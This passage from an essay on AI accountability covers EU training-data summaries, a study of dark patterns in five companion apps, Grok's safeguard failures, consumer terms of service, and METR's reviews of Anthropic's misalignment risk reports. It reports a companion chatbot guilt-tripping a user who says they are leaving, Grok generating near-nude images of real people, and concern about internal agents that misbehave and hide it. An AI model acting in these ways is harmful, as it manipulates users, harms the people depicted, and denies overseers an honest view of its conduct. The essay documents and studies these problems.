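Only three of the 64 got a D+ or worse for transparency, but 27 did for usefulness. Many companies fill in enough of the form to get a middling transparency grade without giving readers much they can act on.

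According to the August post, no provider had said which websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl as a source but not the version they used. Mistral did not identify its crawlers. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a given method to filter out illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether it did. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. The Commission wants summaries to be clearly visible on the provider's website and alongside the model wherever the provider distributes it.

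Phi-4 received an F, but Microsoft never labelled the file as a public summary, and because it released the model in December 2024, its summary isn't due until 2027. The document was still poor. Where the template asks whether the developer used public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can produce a good summary, well-funded companies can too. That is fair for details like a crawler's name or a version number, which take minutes to provide. But some of the small teams had much less to disclose. The researchers marked nearly all the crawling questions "not applicable" for Apertus and SmolLM3, presumably because the models' developers ran no crawlers of their own. Bria used only licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. A company that crawls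 the web itself has to answer the hardest questions on the form, and it faces more legal risk when it answers them.

### How the AI Office responded

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, and describes the supervision before then as very cooperative. Officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that officials had contacted developers who had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately say whether the Commission had approached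 them.

A company can be fined just for ignoring a formal request, though only after a second request. The White House pledges lacked this kind of outside authority. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, which could help with false answers that the lab's scoring can't catch. In early December the lab's page still described the investigation of public summaries as under way.

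### Trade secrets

Companies have a reasonable argument for keeping some of this information private. The choice and mix of training data partly determine how good a model is, and a detailed list would help competitors copy them. The Commission partly accepted this argument and says it varied the level of detail by type of source to protect trade secrets.

Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging a California law in court. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. Orr (2026) explains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that xAI objects on two constitutional grounds. It argues that forcing it to give up trade secrets breaches the Fifth Amendment, and that forcing it to publish a statement at all breaches the First, which protects free speech. In March, a federal judge refused to block the law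 temporarily. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that xAI asked an appeals court on 18 November to reverse that decision, and that the court had not ruled ten days later.

The argument is stronger for some fields than for others. A full list of domains might well show competitors where to find good data. But a properly behaved crawler gives its name to every website it visits, so the name can hardly be secret. It also isn't obvious what a competitor would gain from learning which version of a public archive a company used. Copyright lawsuits may also explain vague answers, and Orr thinks they have given companies a reason to be opaque. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and a list of domains could serve as evidence in a case like that. Companies understandably want to avoid being sued, but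 for the public, the possibility of lawsuits is a reason for disclosure, since the Act requires summaries partly so that people can enforce their rights.

### Whether better summaries would change much

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) doubt that disclosure rules of this kind achieve their aims. They compare the rules with nutrition labels and identify three gaps: between a law's goals and the information it requires, between what companies must disclose and what anyone checks, and between disclosure and changes in company behavior.

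The first gap affects the author with the website. The EU template gives her a description of the data, but to find out whether a company used her work, she needs what Shen and colleagues call "membership access", which would let her submit a text and get a yes or no. Questioning the model is a poor substitute, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it. The second gap is equally difficult for the lab, because outsiders can rarely verify a description of training data without seeing the data itself.

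Orr goes further, arguing that even a complete list of contents wouldn't explain why a company chose those sources, how its crawlers select pages, or how anyone could contest these choices. Research on crawlers suggests that their selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites, and companies could comply fully with the present rules without revealing how it works.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Recommendations* include a central website for all summaries, clearer guidance on what each field should contain, and workshops to test the template with its intended users. These would make summaries easier to find and read, but the author still couldn't look up her own pages. To make that possible, the AI Office would need to require companies to answer individual queries, or have the data inspected by someone they don't control, which goes further than the lab's recommendations.

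## How products are tested and who carries the remaining risk

Many of the test results that AI companies publish with a new model are benchmark scores, which show only how well the model did on the chosen test items. Harm also depends on the product a company builds around the model, the people who use it and their circumstances. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a test can still power an app that pressures lonely people into paying for a subscription.

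In a 2026 profile by the MacArthur Foundation, Birhane said the lab checks whether companies' claims "actually stand up to scrutiny". When a system falls short, she wants evaluators to be able to tell the vendor that it is "not up to standard" and that the vendor is responsible for the harm it may cause. Her approach needs a pass mark. A benchmark ranking doesn't have one, so the top-ranked model may still be unfit for a particular use.

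### Where the criticism comes from

The criticism is older than the lab. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues examined how 100 highly cited papers from the leading conferences NeurIPS and ICML presented the merits of their work. Performance was the most common merit, appearing in 87% of the papers according to an early version of the study cited in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed its potential for harm. In her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane argues that even "technical" values such as accuracy aren't politically neutral, because someone has to decide what a model should be accurate about and which errors matter.

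The papers date from 2008–09 and 2018–19, before NeurIPS began asking researchers to discuss the wider effects of their work. Many highly cited papers also describe general methods, so there may be no particular product to discuss. The study is good evidence of what researchers in the field got credit for, but it doesn't show how companies test their products now.

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations for *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024). They found that few covered images, audio or video, that some kinds of harm had hardly any tests, and that most evaluations examined the model alone and ignored the setting in which people use it. Maribeth Rauh has since joined the lab, but she worked at Google DeepMind at the time, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry. An earlier paper that Rauh co-wrote, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation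 of Generative AI Systems* (2023), sets out how to turn a broad idea of harm into something measurable and calls the steps needed to close the gaps in evaluation "tractable".

### Testing five companion apps

The lab's study of companion apps, *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026), tests the whole product. It covers Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, phone apps that offer simulated friendship or romance with an AI character. The researchers started with a list of more than 130 apps, kept those that focus on relationships and let users customise the character, then chose the five with the most users.

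One researcher tested each app on a factory-reset phone, following a script and recording the screen. In the first round, the researcher signed up and created a character. In the second, they sent a few messages and went through the settings, shops and games without paying. In the third, they bought in-app currency and a subscription, used the paid features and cancelled. They also left the app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. Two researchers independently annotated the recordings from the second and third rounds, then met to compare notes.

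They looked mainly for "dark patterns", designs that steer users' choices or control what users know, and that benefit the designer at the user's expense. A design can count as a dark pattern whatever the designer intended. They also recorded anthropomorphism (presenting the character as human-like), stereotypes, erotic content and technical faults.

| App | Dark patterns | Anthropomorphism | Stereotypes and erotica |
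| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replika | 63 | 51 | 2 |
| Linky | 59 | 18 | 33 |
| HiWaifu | 53 | 19 | 3 |
| Paradot | 51 | 58 | 13 |
| Nomi | 50 | 25 | 4 |
| Total | 276 | 171 | 55 |

They also recorded 65 technical faults. (The paper gives a total of 575 annotations, but its categories add up to 567.)

The five apps differ a lot in how human-like or sexual they are, but they have a similar number of dark patterns. Most are meant to make money or keep people using the app. A typical one is a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny "X" for declining. Linky put its daily rewards on the subscription page so users would see the offer every day. Paradot charged more for white skin tones than for any others. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!" when the researcher said they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app.

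A benchmark of the underlying model would have missed the buttons, the prices and Linky's dozens of daily notifications. It would also have missed some of the anthropomorphism, since 67 of the 171 instances were in the app's interface and only 84 were clearly in content the model generated. Replika, for example, shows each user a "diary" of what the character supposedly did while the user was away.

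But a benchmark would have been better for studying Nomi's plea, because a tester could send hundreds of farewells to each app's model and count how often it tried to make the user feel guilty. Rauh and colleagues sent one to each app, and they acknowledge that single messages are not a systematic evaluation of a model.

The counts also don't measure severity. A small "X" counts as one dark pattern, as might a character that begs a user to stay. Rauh and colleagues did not measure whether anyone came to harm. They observed only what a new user would see in November 2025, from an account registered as a man looking for a female character. Annotators disagreed on about 6% of the annotations, a low rate, but it includes only disagreements that remained after the pairs had compared notes.

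Some users like the human-like design that worries the researchers. The team searched 13,984 Google Play reviews and, for each app and type of behaviour, read the 20 that most closely matched a description of that behaviour. Human-like design came up more often in favourable reviews than in unfavourable ones. Users' enjoyment doesn't show that the design is safe, particularly if it makes the app hard to leave, but a regulator would find it harder to restrict a feature people want than one that simply tricks them.

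Rauh and colleagues make their recommendations to regulators and lawmakers rather than to the five companies. They want the EU to classify services with significant potential for forming relationships as "high-risk" under the AI Act, and to require safety assessments before companion apps go on sale. They also think authorities could act on some problems immediately. Linky and Nomi reserved the right to use people's data for "any purpose", which the researchers say breaches EU data protection law. Italy's data protection authority has already fined Replika €5 million over similar issues. The AI Accountability Lab has published a policy brief on companion apps.

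### Documenting what Grok did

Nana Nwachukwu's work on Grok, xAI's chatbot, began when she was researching media capture and came across dozens of cases in which users had already used it to generate nearly nude images of real people. Vasylchenko reports that Nwachukwu went on to document more than 500 cases and published them as a dataset.

A collection like this is strong evidence that Grok's safeguards failed repeatedly in ordinary use. It can't show how often they failed, because that would require also counting the requests Grok refused. Vasylchenko credits the dataset with prompting several countries, including the UK, Malaysia, Indonesia and Australia, to acknowledge that regulators needed to intervene. Nwachukwu's influence is hard to separate from that of others reporting on Grok, but her work did at least reach authorities with the power to act. She thinks the EU's Digital Services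 Act, which governs online platforms, still doesn't properly capture the damage to victims.

After people used Grok to create child sexual abuse material, its sister company X reiterated that only users are responsible for what Grok generates. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites that response as an example of a wider practice.

### What users agree to

Pandit and colleagues read the terms of six generative AI services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek) from the point of view of a consumer in the EU. They used the versions online on 6 November 2025, 21 documents in all, and included a linked document only if the terms made it part of the contract. Two annotators separately answered 59 questions about each service. In 86 cases, they gave different answers or only one of them found the relevant information. They settled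 these by rereading the text with a colleague who had experience of legal terms.

None of the six companies described the specific features it was providing or promised any level of quality, even to paying customers. All could change the service without notice, and all made users solely responsible for what they typed and what the model produced, including when a third party complained. Users who broke the rules could lose their accounts, but no company explained which breaches would lead to suspension and which to termination.

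The companies kept broader rights for themselves. All except Google stated in their terms that they would train models on users' conversations unless the user opted out. According to earlier research, Google's privacy policy says something similar, but it wasn't part of the terms. Anthropic would still use a conversation after an opt-out if the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Yet every company except DeepSeek prohibited customers from using the model's output to train their own models. Mistral's terms also prohibited the "customer" from reporting a serious incident to an authority unless AI law required it. That clause was probably meant for contracts with businesses, but the terms didn't distinguish businesses from individuals. If it applied to consumers, it could discourage them from contacting the outside bodies that accountability depends on.

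Pandit and colleagues argue that some of the duties are impossible to fulfil without breaking the terms. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a short story and posts it on her website. The terms make her responsible for ensuring that the story doesn't infringe anyone's copyright. Whether it does may depend on whether the model has reproduced part of a text OpenAI trained it on, and she can't see the training data. She could try to get the model to output passages it has memorised, but the terms prohibit reverse engineering and "jailbreaking" (getting round a model's safeguards), and she could lose her account for breaking that rule. Her safe option is to change her prompt and hope for a different result.

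She can reduce the risk by searching the web for suspicious sentences or deciding not to publish the story. Holding people responsible for what they choose to publish is also reasonable, and a company can't supervise every use of its product. But making her solely responsible is hard to justify. OpenAI chose the training data, trained the model and added hidden instructions to her prompt, so it is in a much better position than she is to prevent the infringement.

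The terms may not be enforceable as written. EU law restricts contract terms that go against good faith and create a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. Pandit and colleagues call most of the clauses they criticise "potentially unfair" and leave the decision to the authorities. But they consider a DeepSeek clause that applied only Chinese law, wherever the customer lived, to be unfair. Even a clause that a court would reject can keep a customer who believes it from complaining.

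Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that disclaiming warranties is probably common well beyond AI. They looked only at the contracts, so a company may explain its service more fully elsewhere. Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI have changed some of their terms or policies since the study, but a preliminary check found that several of the main problems remained.

### Repeatable tests and outside testers

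One advantage of benchmarks over the companion study is that another team can run the same test and compare the results. Anyone repeating the companion study would find that the apps had changed, and might draw the line between marketing and manipulation somewhere else. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says that repeatable tests and expertise matter in outside evaluation, as well as access.

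A fixed test stops being informative once models do too well on it. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

The leading companies can also answer that they no longer rely only on their own tests. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. METR published the results as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment covered the risk from misaligned AI agents that the companies use internally, meaning agents that behave in ways their developer didn't intend and may hide it.

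Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. It bases this on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR tentatively agreed with the rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

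The review was not entirely favorable to Anthropic. Anthropic could veto it or redact any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. An earlier METR review may have had some practical effect. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public version of its February report in line with changes discussed in the review.

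### How an invited review differs from an audit

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's account of its evidence without examining its systems.

Anthropic has since offered better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

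But Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, and used that right heavily in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing, which is much better than publishing nothing, but readers can't check the reasoning. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low. It also thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

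In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to the companies to be independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. These ties are a reason for caution, but METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings suggests that it doesn't simply protect its friends. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer.

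METR counts as independent by the Broken Bus study's definition, but it works with Anthropic's permission and lacks the right of access that Birhane and her co-authors want outside auditors to have. It could not have ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model even if it had concluded that the risk was high.

What an audit examines also matters. The lab wants its audits to start from the interests of the people most exposed to harm, while METR reviewed Anthropic's own argument about catastrophic risk. Even if Anthropic had proved all eight of its claims, the terms that Pandit and colleagues read would still have made Claude users solely liable for the model's output.
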